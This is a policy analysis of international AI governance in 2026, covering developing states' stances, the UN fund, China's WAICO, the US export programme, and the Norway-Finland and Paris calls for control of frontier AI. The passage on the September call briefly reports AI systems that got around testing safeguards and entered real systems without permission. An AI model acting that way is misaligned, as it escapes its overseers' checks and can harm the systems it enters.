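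Pakistan supports a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons even though it has a large army, makes its own drones, and might well use such weapons one day. Evidently, a state may support a prohibition that would require it to give something up if it expects its rival to give up more.

Governments in all regions, including those of developing states, buy face recognition and other tools for watching their citizens. In developing states, calls for a ban on such surveillance come mainly from digital-rights groups, while governments have mostly been silent. This supports the idea that states prefer to ban things they do not plan to use. It also means that the Alliance's position cannot be taken as that of the governments it lobbies.

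Governments will sometimes give up civilian access to an AI tool. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after users had it produce sexualised images of real people. The blocks also cut off harmless uses of a general-purpose tool until xAI offered better safeguards. But they were short, each government could lift its own at any time, and other chatbots remained available, none of which would be true of a permanent worldwide ceiling.

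A rule against AI that helps people make biological weapons is the most awkward case for the reasoning above. Hardly any state would admit to wanting such help, a well-designed rule would inconvenience some biologists but few other users, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention provides the legal basis. Developing states should therefore eagerly support such a rule, yet the G77's statements on the Global Dialogue do not mention the subject.

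A ban on AI help with biological weapons may have less support than a treaty on autonomous weapons partly because it would bind developers rather than armies, and because few governments can test whether a model obeys it. The long campaign on autonomous weapons probably matters too. It began in 2013 and has had regional conferences, friendly governments as hosts and 13 years of expert meetings. Frontier AI has had nothing comparable in Africa or Latin America. Some of the support for a weapons treaty may therefore come from patient diplomacy, and a ban on AI help with biological weapons might win similar support in time.

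The legal argument is also less one-sided than the campaign suggests. India has argued, roughly, that no new treaty is necessary because humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks by any weapon. Under one draft in Geneva in November 2026, a new agreement would have served mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law, adding new rules only "where necessary".

### Still no binding treaty

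Wide support has not yet produced a treaty on autonomous weapons. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the CCW's 128 parties agreed on a text defining the weapons in September 2026. They met in Geneva two months later to decide what to do with it. Halfway through that conference, 98 states supported a binding treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The count is lower than 130, probably because many supporters do not belong to the convention or did not speak.

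A clear majority of states initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in leading a push to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. Pakistan told the conference that the conference's decision would determine the convention's credibility.

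The text then weakened almost hour by hour. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., the draft no longer included prohibitions, and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

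The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is still undecided. Reuters and AFP described this as a step towards regulation, while the *Guardian* called it a collapse. Løvold, who works for an organisation that promotes international law, takes the more pessimistic view. He is right about the main point, since Russia, the United States or any other party can still veto a binding rule.

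Supporters could instead take the matter to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. States did this in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons and adopted it the following year. In 2013 the Assembly also adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. Recent resolutions have received more than 160 votes, so supporters could lose dozens of governments and still win. But a treaty made this way would bind only the states that joined, and the nuclear powers have all stayed out of the 2017 treaty.

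## Offers of money, computing power and partnership

Developing states backed a treaty on autonomous weapons although nobody offered them money or computing power. Their support for a limit on frontier AI would probably depend on such an offer, because the limit would restrict a civilian technology they want. By late 2026 they could consider a proposed UN fund, a new international organisation led by China, and an American export programme. None of these requires the recipient to accept a limit on frontier models.

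### The UN's proposed fund

The Global Digital Compact asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for ways to pay for capacity-building. His July 2025 response, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), proposes a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. In New Delhi in February 2026, he asked for $3 billion, which he called less than 1 percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). That is true only of companies with annual revenue above $300 billion, such as Amazon and Apple.

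The plan sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" at the bottom to those that train their own large models at the top. The money would go first to the bottom tier, where electricity is unreliable, specialists are scarce and most governments have no AI strategy. Over two to four years, it would pay for a minimum of computing power, data, skills and models that a country can adapt. India and Brazil would get little from the fund, but they could use a separate scheme that matches countries with donated computing time and expertise.

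A committee of donors, UN agencies, recipients' representatives and other groups would guide the spending. The plan does not specify how votes would be divided, so it does not guarantee recipients the equal say that developing countries have in the Montreal Protocol's fund.

The fund could release grants as a country reaches agreed milestones. A related option would cancel part of a country's debt if its government invested the same amount in AI, with milestones such as training a set number of specialists. Both arrangements would require governments to do more with AI. The closest thing to a condition on conduct is a remark that donated resources should fit "shared normative commitments", which the report does not define.

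All contributions would be voluntary. Under one option, large technology platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $30 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $6 trillion at the higher one. The UN's precedent is an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. But passengers have to pay that charge in the countries that levy it, whereas a company could stop donating after a bad year.

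It is unclear how much, if anything, anyone has pledged. Neither the 2025 report nor the New Delhi speech names a donor. According to the United Nations, Guterres had promised to begin consulting governments and potential funders, but UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) still described him as calling for the money. In September 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo's prime minister was still endorsing a proposal.

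Even the full $3 billion, divided evenly among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, would give each only about $33 million. Larger sums have been announced, but they may be less certain. A summit in Rwanda in 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion African AI fund, and the UN report warns that several recent announcements of this kind did not make clear where the money would come from.

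### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Ishaq Dar attended for Pakistan. Two months after the ceremony, Dar warned the Security Council about gatekeeping.

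Eight more countries soon joined. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European standards office in China, lists 16 members in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia. India, Nigeria, Mexico, Egypt and Saudi Arabia are not on the list. Ludovika, a Hungarian university's website, attributes India's absence partly to Pakistan's membership and Pakistan's use of Chinese weapons in its last clash with India.

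The WAICO agreement covers only civilian AI, according to an article-by-article analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. WAICO is supposed to match members' needs with suppliers, build capacity, encourage open-source AI, and align members' "governance rules and technical standards". Any state may apply to join, and a member may leave with a year's notice.

China has no veto. A council of all members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those voting. With 29 members, 20 would make a quorum, and 14 of those could outvote China. But the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras worries that if few others follow, China and one partner could make decisions for the whole organisation. In November China became the first member to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*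 (2026), which counts 38 founding members.

WAICO's members must pay annual dues. The council will set these according to each country's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union, and may consider the country's capacity to pay. WAICO can also accept money from companies and individuals if the council approves, and can earn revenue from its projects.

The functions that Magliveras lists include no guaranteed sum of money or amount of computing power. Xi (2026) made more specific promises for China the next day in *Full text*, his speech at the World AI Conference. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years, AI centres run with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Spread across the G77, the training comes to seven or eight places per country per year. The weather system could be worth far more to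 a country that suffers floods and has few forecasters. Xi made these offers to developing countries in general, so a government apparently does not have to join WAICO to benefit.

One of WAICO's four purposes is to address AI's risks together and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI. None of its listed purposes or functions bans a behaviour, caps capability or requires developers to test models. Xi was more specific in his speech, calling for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a reference to American export controls.

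Magliveras thinks WAICO might produce binding principles without a new treaty, and China's expertise would give China great influence over them. In its article, SESEC asks whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. If China ever wanted a limit on frontier AI, it could propose one through WAICO to nearly forty governments, but so far it has used WAICO to offer cooperation.

### The American AI export programme

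The American AI Exports Program helps American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages, which combine chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. The U.S. Department of Commerce calls the approved packages a "menu" that American officials will offer to foreign buyers.

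Most of the benefits of the American AI Exports Program go to the sellers. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists support from American officials, priority in export licensing and referrals for federal financing. Financing may reduce a buyer's initial expense, but this is a sales programme and the buyer still pays. The programme also excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026).

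The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported that companies had submitted 78 applications when the call closed on 30 June. These came from would-be exporters, so they don't show how much demand there is in developing countries. The Commerce Department was still reviewing them in July and named no buyers.

The June cut-off of Anthropic's models came at a bad time, during the application period. The International Trade Administration (2026) had promised to supply "trusted partners around the world" and hoped that the next generation of AI infrastructure would rest on American technology, standards and values. A buyer that remembered the cut-off would want to know what would happen to its hospitals that relied on American AI if Washington no longer considered it a trusted partner.

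The United States also leads Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama and Kazakhstan were among ten new partners at a summit in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a "pro-growth" approach to AI. The money offered afterwards, in three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, was for faster shipping of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after the summit, so a country can evidently accept invitations from both powers.

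### How the offers compare

| | UN fund | WAICO | American programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the recipient | Little for grants, though some options involve loans | Annual dues, and possibly charges for projects | A commercial price, perhaps with federal financing |
| Conditions | Progress in building AI capacity | Dues and the council's decisions | American export licences and no Chinese technology in the package |
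| Control over data | Favours local storage and national data sets | Depends on the project | Depends on the contract and where the data sits |
| Dependence | On donors who can stop giving | On Chinese suppliers, though less with open models | On American suppliers and officials |

For a country like Malawi, the UN offers the best terms but has the least to deliver. China and the United States can supply working systems now, but both have laws that should worry a government with sensitive records. American courts can order American providers to hand over data they store abroad, and Chinese organisations must by law assist their country's intelligence services.

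A government can avoid most of this by running an open model on its own machines. NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reports that Chinese open models appeal especially to developing countries because they often cost less than American ones. But a government that downloads one has no right to the next version. In DigiChina's *Forum*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer notes speculation that Chinese companies will soon stop releasing their models openly, partly because frontier training is expensive.

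### Proposals that exchange access for restraint

Researchers have suggested using benefits like these to win support for limits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues (2025), distinguishes three things that could be shared: inputs to AI such as chips, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. Money is the most flexible for a poor country, but it may arrive very late. Under the "windfall clause" that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if these became enormous relative to the world economy. Until then, Malawi would receive nothing and the clause would not restrain the companies.

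In *Chips for Peace* (2024), O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies, which control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI with other members. They would also act together to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. The plan would give developing states a reason to join, but it would also leave the allies in control of the chips, which Pakistan and others fear.

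Other proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines inspections with technical help. Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an international AI organisation certify whether each country enforces common safety standards. Members would refuse to import AI products from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. These penalties would hurt a small exporter much more than the United States.

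The IAEA funds most of its inspections from compulsory dues, but its technical help for developing countries depends largely on voluntary contributions. The G77 has complained about this for years. An AI agency funded the same way would have secure funding to enforce limits, but the benefits for developing countries would depend on donors' willingness to give.

A publicly owned research facility would give members a share in the technology itself. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members pay roughly according to national income. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues (2023), describes a partnership that would build or buy advanced models and spread access to them. Unlike CERN, whose founding convention requires it to publish its results, an AI laboratory could not safely publish a model that helps people make weapons. A public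 laboratory would help limit AI development only if no one else were allowed to train models above a certain size, as in some treaty proposals. Regional pools of chips, such as those proposed at Bridgetown in Barbados, are a more modest form of shared ownership.

### One bargain in detail

The following example of an exchange combines these proposals, with invented terms. Suppose Ghana makes an agreement with the United States, the Netherlands and the other countries that supply advanced chips. Under the agreement, anyone who wants to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations needs a licence from an international agency, whether they are OpenAI or a company in Accra.

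Ghana writes the ceiling into its law, registers every large data centre and admits inspectors. Ghana gives up little at present by doing this, because no Ghanaian company trains models above the ceiling. In return for their concessions, the suppliers are assured that a developer cannot escape the ceiling by moving to Ghana.

The suppliers give Ghana the use of 2,000 advanced chips for ten years, and access to licensed models on the same day their own citizens get it. Running all year, the chips provide about 17.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $35 million a year at $2 an hour. That is slightly more than each vulnerable country's share of the UN's $3 billion.

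Ghana can check the first promise by counting chip-hours. Access to models is harder to verify, because a company might quietly supply a slower or weaker version. The agency could ask the model the same test questions in Accra and in New York every month and compare the answers.

The checks on Ghana have to go beyond counting chips, because the 2,000 chips offered as a reward for accepting the ceiling would be enough to break it. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for a good chip from 2023, all 2,000 would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 145 days. Inspectors would need records of how many chips each job used and for how long, though they would not necessarily have to read the data.

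If Ghana allowed a secret training run, the agency would give it a month to explain and then tell the suppliers to suspend the service. The suppliers could do this immediately if the chips were in a foreign data centre. If the chips were in Accra, Ghana could keep using them until they wore out, unless they could be locked remotely.

Default by the suppliers is a bigger problem, because Ghana has almost no way to retaliate. It could leave the agreement, but nobody would fear that it was about to train a frontier model. The suppliers should therefore deposit perhaps two years' costs, or $70 million, with a development bank. If the agency found that they had failed to deliver, the bank would give Ghana the money to buy computing time elsewhere. The treaty could also then release all recipient states from the ceiling at once, which would worry the suppliers much more than Ghana's departure.

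### Misuse, broken promises and rival suppliers

A government could stay below the ceiling and still use its new chips to watch opponents or search for flaws in a neighbour's networks. Suppliers would want to monitor for this, but a supplier that can monitor use closely may also see confidential data and can probably switch the service off. The safest way to share a powerful model therefore leaves the recipient heavily dependent on the supplier.

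Recipients have good reason to doubt promises of future benefits, given the history of climate finance and nuclear supply. A state that gives something up now in exchange for help in 2035 also has less to bargain with once it has complied.

The UN report suggests funding AI infrastructure on the model of vaccine bonds, which would partly protect recipients if donors broke their promises. Donor governments make legally binding pledges that last 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges. The proceeds go to vaccination programmes immediately, so the programmes would already have the money if a donor later failed to pay. This would work for data centres and training, but it could not guarantee access to future models, because they cannot be handed over in advance.

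Competition between suppliers limits the conditions that any of them can attach to an offer. Suppose a government values an American package at 100 before conditions, and the best system it can get without conditions at 80. It will accept the package only if the conditions reduce its value by less than 20. If a better open model raises the second figure to 95, that limit falls to 5. This gap, the frontier premium, determines how much restraint a supplier can demand in return. A government that can accept both offers, as Kazakhstan did with the two powers' partnerships, may be willing to give up even less.

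The United Arab Emirates shows that conditions attached to an offer can work when the benefit is large. The Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems to get American technology, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under an agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments. However, Washington used its leverage against China, and G42 did not agree to any limit on AI capability.

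If the United States and China both required the same restraint, a government would have nowhere else to buy frontier systems, though it could still use models it had already downloaded. The two powers now compete for customers, so each has a reason to impose few conditions.

### The effect on states' willingness to accept limits

In theory, access without conditions should make governments less willing to accept a limit, because they need not give anything up for a benefit they already have. Chinese open models are the most likely to have had this effect, because they have reached users. The UN fund remains a proposal, WAICO is still preparing to operate and the American programme had named no buyers by July.

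The evidence does not settle whether this happened. The G77 put development first in 2025, before WAICO existed and before the American programme invited its first proposals, so neither can have caused that priority. States' behaviour since then does not fit the theory either. Pakistan signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026 and in September came closer than most to accepting a limit. Argentina joined Pax Silica in June and then rejected regulation outright, but President Milei's dislike of government control explains that at least as well as any American benefit.

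A proper test would need a government to accept or refuse a real offer of access in exchange for a limit on frontier AI, and neither power has made such an offer.

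## Who backed control of frontier AI in 2026, and what the resistance changed

Between September and November 2026, governments published two appeals for control of frontier models, and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Barbados. Few developing states signed either appeal at first. But all three initiatives promised wider access to AI or to the means of testing it, so developing states had evidently influenced how others ask for control. Their reluctance probably did much less to prevent a binding limit, because the United States rejected the idea outright and China did not propose one.

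### The call by Norway and Finland

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, published their call on 21 September, the day before leaders began speaking at the General Assembly. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), cites recent cases of AI systems that got around testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. It then makes three requests:

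- Companies should develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

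None of these is a binding limit. The call asks companies for "mandatory" testing but does not say who would require it or what should happen to a model that fails. If a company trained a model that crossed one of the thresholds, the new institution would call governments to a meeting, but nothing in the text would require the company to stop during the meeting or afterwards. The thresholds also have yet to be written.

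On access, the call urges governments to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries", which is very close to what Pakistan's foreign minister asked for two days later. The call offers no money for this, and it gives governments that fear exclusion no means of enforcing it.

The organisers gathered signatures quickly, partly through personal contacts. Støre texted Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, who replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report this exchange in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (*Wall Street Journal*) and describe a club of Western presidents and prime ministers behind the push. A list made this way depends on whose numbers the organisers have, so a missing name is weak evidence of an objection.

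### Who signed it

*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. The signatories included Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and both Finland's president and its prime minister. Stanciuc gave 21 countries the next day, and the Future of Life Institute gave 22, apparently by counting leaders as countries.

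G77 membership is a reasonable test of which signatories belong to the Global South, because governments choose it themselves. Five of the original 20 states are members: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Three of these are rich, and none is among the world's poorest countries. Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye, which also signed, are much poorer than Singapore but are not in the G77.

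By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had backed the call, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News report republished by Global Issues. The total came without names, so the table gives a range for the G77's share, assuming no state withdrew. The lower figure assumes that none of the new backers were G77 members, and the higher figure assumes that all of them were. The table treats the Paris Call of 9 November the same way.

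| Appeal and date | States | G77 members | G77 share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Norway and Finland, 21 September | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Norway and Finland, 20 November | 32 | 5 to 17 | 16–53% |
| Paris Call, 9 November | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Paris Call, 20 November | 17 | 1 to 12 | 6–71% |

Even 17 signatories would be only about 13 percent of the G77. At the launch, fewer than 4 percent of its members signed, compared with about a quarter of the roughly 60 UN members outside it. This difference fits the view that developing states were reluctant.

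The gap in support between G77 members and other states nearly disappears among the 27 countries whose ministers had promised in Seoul in 2024 to identify thresholds for severe AI risks. Three of the ten G77 members in that group (Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) signed the new call at its launch, as did six of the other 17 (Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Türkiye). With so few countries, the difference between 30 and 35 percent is negligible. The gap comes almost entirely from states that had not made the Seoul promise. Among those states, two of more than 120 G77 members joined the call, compared with nine of about 40 others.

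Earlier involvement therefore seems to matter at least as much as being a developing country. A ministry that had sent people to Bletchley Park or Seoul had someone who could read the Norwegian text and advise a president within days. Most G77 governments had no one who could do this. They may also have objected to the text, but the two explanations are hard to separate, because a government that has never studied the subject has good reason to be wary of signing.

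India, Indonesia and Nigeria had all signed in Seoul but did not sign at the launch, and neither did Brazil. India's decision is the hardest to explain from the call's text alone. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, wanted each nation to develop its own models, and the call would let India do so as long as Indian companies tested them. But an institution that could verify compliance might one day seek to inspect an Indian data centre, and India has refused similar nuclear inspections before. France, Britain and Japan did not sign either, so a country could have reasons for not signing that had nothing to do with development.

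Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan all signed, even though they had joined China's new AI organisation that summer. South Africa's foreign minister had said that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules. Joining early is one way to get one, although neither Kenya nor South Africa had much visible part in the drafting.

Some campaigners found the text too mild. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, responded on its behalf to the week's speeches and appeals. He welcomed the calls for pacing and capacity-building but wanted every country to license AI developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. Companies that could not meet basic safety requirements would lose access to the market. None of the 20 governments had asked for these binding limits.

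### The Paris Call

France, which had not signed the September call at its launch, presented its own call on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had already signed the September call, so the Paris call initially added only one state. The bigger change was that ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

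The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and collect them in a public repository. This would help a country with a small testing team. If a French laboratory published its method for checking whether a model helps with cyberattacks, a tester in Nairobi could run the same check in Swahili without inventing it.

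The Paris Call is much more specific about the dangers of AI than the declarations from the 2025 Paris summit and from New Delhi. It mentions cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over models that act on their own. It commits developers to strict safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. That commitment means little in countries that have no such authority.

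Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms, but that the text contains no deadlines or common risk limits. The French Center for AI Safety, one of the organisers of the red-lines campaign, called the text weak. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

Reports differ on how many states joined the declaration, mostly because it remained open and more states kept joining. Six had joined on 9 November and 17 by 20 November. Three days later, President Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He was counting people, and one country can account for two of them, as Finland did in September, so an eighteenth state may not have joined.

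Macron also argued that agreement with the call's principles should be a condition of market access, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), another republished UN report. This went well beyond the document, since a government that applied such a condition would make a voluntary promise binding on any company that wanted to sell there.

### The Bridgetown summit

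Barbados and the UN held their summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people came, though the organisers had expected about 150. The organisers excluded military uses of AI. They also planned no negotiated text, so governments could not block the result and did not have to accept it. Norway and Finland were due to send ministers, the United States a senior diplomat, and China some experts.

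Half of the summit's purpose was development. One roundtable covered access, inclusion and languages. The Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants also proposed jointly providing every country with a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI.

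A regional pool suits small countries because none of them needs many chips all year. If 15 Caribbean states shared 2,000 chips, the number in the earlier Ghana example, an equal division would give each constant use of about 133. But a team in Belize could borrow 1,000 for a weekend to test a new health chatbot while other members did not need them. The pool would need rules on whose jobs come first, especially after a hurricane, when every weather office in the region would want to use it at the same time.

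Such a pool would also be of some use for safety. The day before the summit, the UN's Scientific Panel reported in a brief that models work worse, and can be less safe, in languages such as Caribbean creoles and those spoken in Africa. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a health ministry could use even a modest pool to check whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in Haitian Creole. The pool would be of little help in finding out whether a laboratory in California had lost control of an unreleased model.

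Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Lulu Ranne, a Finnish minister, thought the summit had heeded the call by Norway and Finland, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. She had an interest in saying so, but her ministry's account of the main message also gave prominence to sharing AI's benefits more evenly.

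Mottley wanted something stricter than either appeal. Answering questions on stage, she agreed that an AI company should have to pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to shut out a company's models in an emergency, and thought this should be a condition of sale.

In June, India had worried that an American official could switch off a model that Indians depended on. Mottley wanted the buyer to be able to switch a system off too. That would protect Barbados from a faulty system that its own bank had bought, but not from an agent on a server in Virginia that attacked the bank over the internet. A small state would therefore still need someone to control the developer.

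### A framework without a treaty

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states at the summit to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, which he wanted them to finish within a year. The framework would cover common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards; basic transparency; independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models; and support so that every country could put these into practice.

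Three days earlier, his envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, had told reporters that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation." Countries could use it to build national arrangements for AI safety.

Many standards provide oversight without being regulation. A private board, for example, writes international accounting rules that have no legal force by themselves, and companies follow them because governments and stock exchanges require it. The framework would likewise remain advice if no government wrote its tests into law. If Kenya, Germany and Barbados each adopted the same UN test as law, a developer that wanted customers in all three would have to pass it.

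Gill explained the modest design partly by saying that many countries cannot test a model someone else has built, or prepare for a serious incident. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Mottley said that safety and inclusion are inseparable and that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. Both therefore treated capacity-building as part of AI safety. The framework is weaker in one respect than what Norway and Finland had suggested, because Guterres's list does not mention thresholds or a meeting of states when a model crosses one.

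### Washington's refusal and Beijing's absence

The American government had rejected international control of AI well before these appeals. At the Security Council's meeting on AI in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He told the Council much the same thing a year later.

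Pressure to slow AI development came from inside the United States as well. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk also said development needed to slow. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta distanced his company from the idea. President Trump called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" and saw a "SICK conspiracy" behind efforts to limit the technology, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report. The following week he told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

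On 29 September Trump invited about 20 executives and investors to lunch, where he and his guests signed a "morally binding" commitment. It recommends controls during training, a team at each company to prevent intrusions, and an external auditor. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, reports that Zuckerberg explained the auditor's findings would go to the company's own board. No public authority would receive them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been planning their own private standards body since July.

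China's position is less clear. The country was "not opposed" to international oversight of AI within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). It signed neither appeal, although Xi Jinping had said in July that AI must always remain under human control, which is also the main principle of the September call.

China may have disliked joining a list that European leaders had written, or the prospect of foreign inspectors in its data centres, or it may not have been asked. The venue alone would be a weak reason to refuse, since Norway and Finland addressed their third request to UN members and wanted to build on existing mechanisms. China could propose a limit in the General Assembly, where it has many friends, but it has not, so its openness to UN oversight has not yet required it to give anything up.

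### What consensus removed from the texts

The G77's priorities could have weakened binding limits because the UN usually adopts AI texts by consensus. In May 2026 the Group warned against restricting the flow of technology, which suggests that many members would have disputed such limits, so anyone drafting a text for 193 governments had good reason to leave them out.

But the United States drafted the UN's first AI text and put no such limit in it. The published 2025 drafts do not show who removed the stronger language on risk.

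The autumn appeals are a better test because the G77 had little influence over them. Fifteen of the 20 states behind the September call were outside the Group, as were five of the first six in Paris. These governments did not need India's or Nigeria's consent. If Southern objections were the main reason UN texts lacked limits, these appeals should have contained a red line, or at least a ceiling with a date.

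They contain neither, but they go further than the UN's resolutions by naming loss of control, proposing an institution that could verify compliance, and mentioning thresholds. This difference roughly indicates what the UN gave up in seeking consensus, which was clearer language about danger and a more ambitious idea for an institution. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since the UN's texts predate the incidents of summer 2026.

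Norway and Finland seem more likely to have softened the Paris Call to keep companies on board, ten of which signed it, than to attract developing states. The sentence about access was surely meant for those states, but a government that only feared losing access would not need the organisers to drop a deadline for testing, or a penalty for failing a test in California.

### Time spent on development

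Development priorities could also have done harm by taking up time on the agenda. A good part of the one-day safety summit in Bridgetown went to languages, inclusion and chips, and its call to action asked for investment. A campaigner who hoped that the first UN summit on AI safety would begin drafting prohibitions could fairly feel that the time had been spent on other things.

Safety and development competed for time less than it seemed, because some of that time served both. A national team that can test models or contain a cyberattack helps with both aims, and Gill presented the lack of such teams as the problem the summit had to solve. More computing power for start-ups does not help with safety in the same way. The call to action does not distinguish between these kinds of support, so a donor could answer it in full without funding any safety tests.

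By comparison, the 15-member Security Council gave a whole meeting to the safety of advanced AI in September. The extra time did not bring the participants any nearer to a binding rule, although one meeting is a small sample and a permanent committee might have got further.

The promise to identify risk thresholds had already been dropped at the Paris AI summit in 2025, so a rich host can evidently fill an agenda with other topics just as India can.

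### The missing signatures

The most visible weakness of the 2026 calls is their small membership. Five of the September text's 20 signatories at launch were G77 members, so a critic's description of it as the work of a Western club would be close to accurate. Washington can ignore 20 governments more easily than 150. Broad support from developing states would have changed this immediately.

It is less clear what the G77's signatures would have changed in practice. In 2025 the United States and China had 90 percent of the computing power in the world's largest known AI clusters. If every other state had signed the call, including all of the G77, the signatories together would have had only about 10 percent. The absence of the United States and China mattered most for control, and neither government has ever taken its position from the G77.

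Developing countries also have some power as customers. More than half the users of four leading chatbots lived in these countries in 2025, though they presumably brought in much less than half of the revenue. If these countries all required the same test before a model went on sale, developers would probably comply, because the test would cost them less than losing so many users. Macron's idea of a condition for market access would work far better if India, Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia took part.

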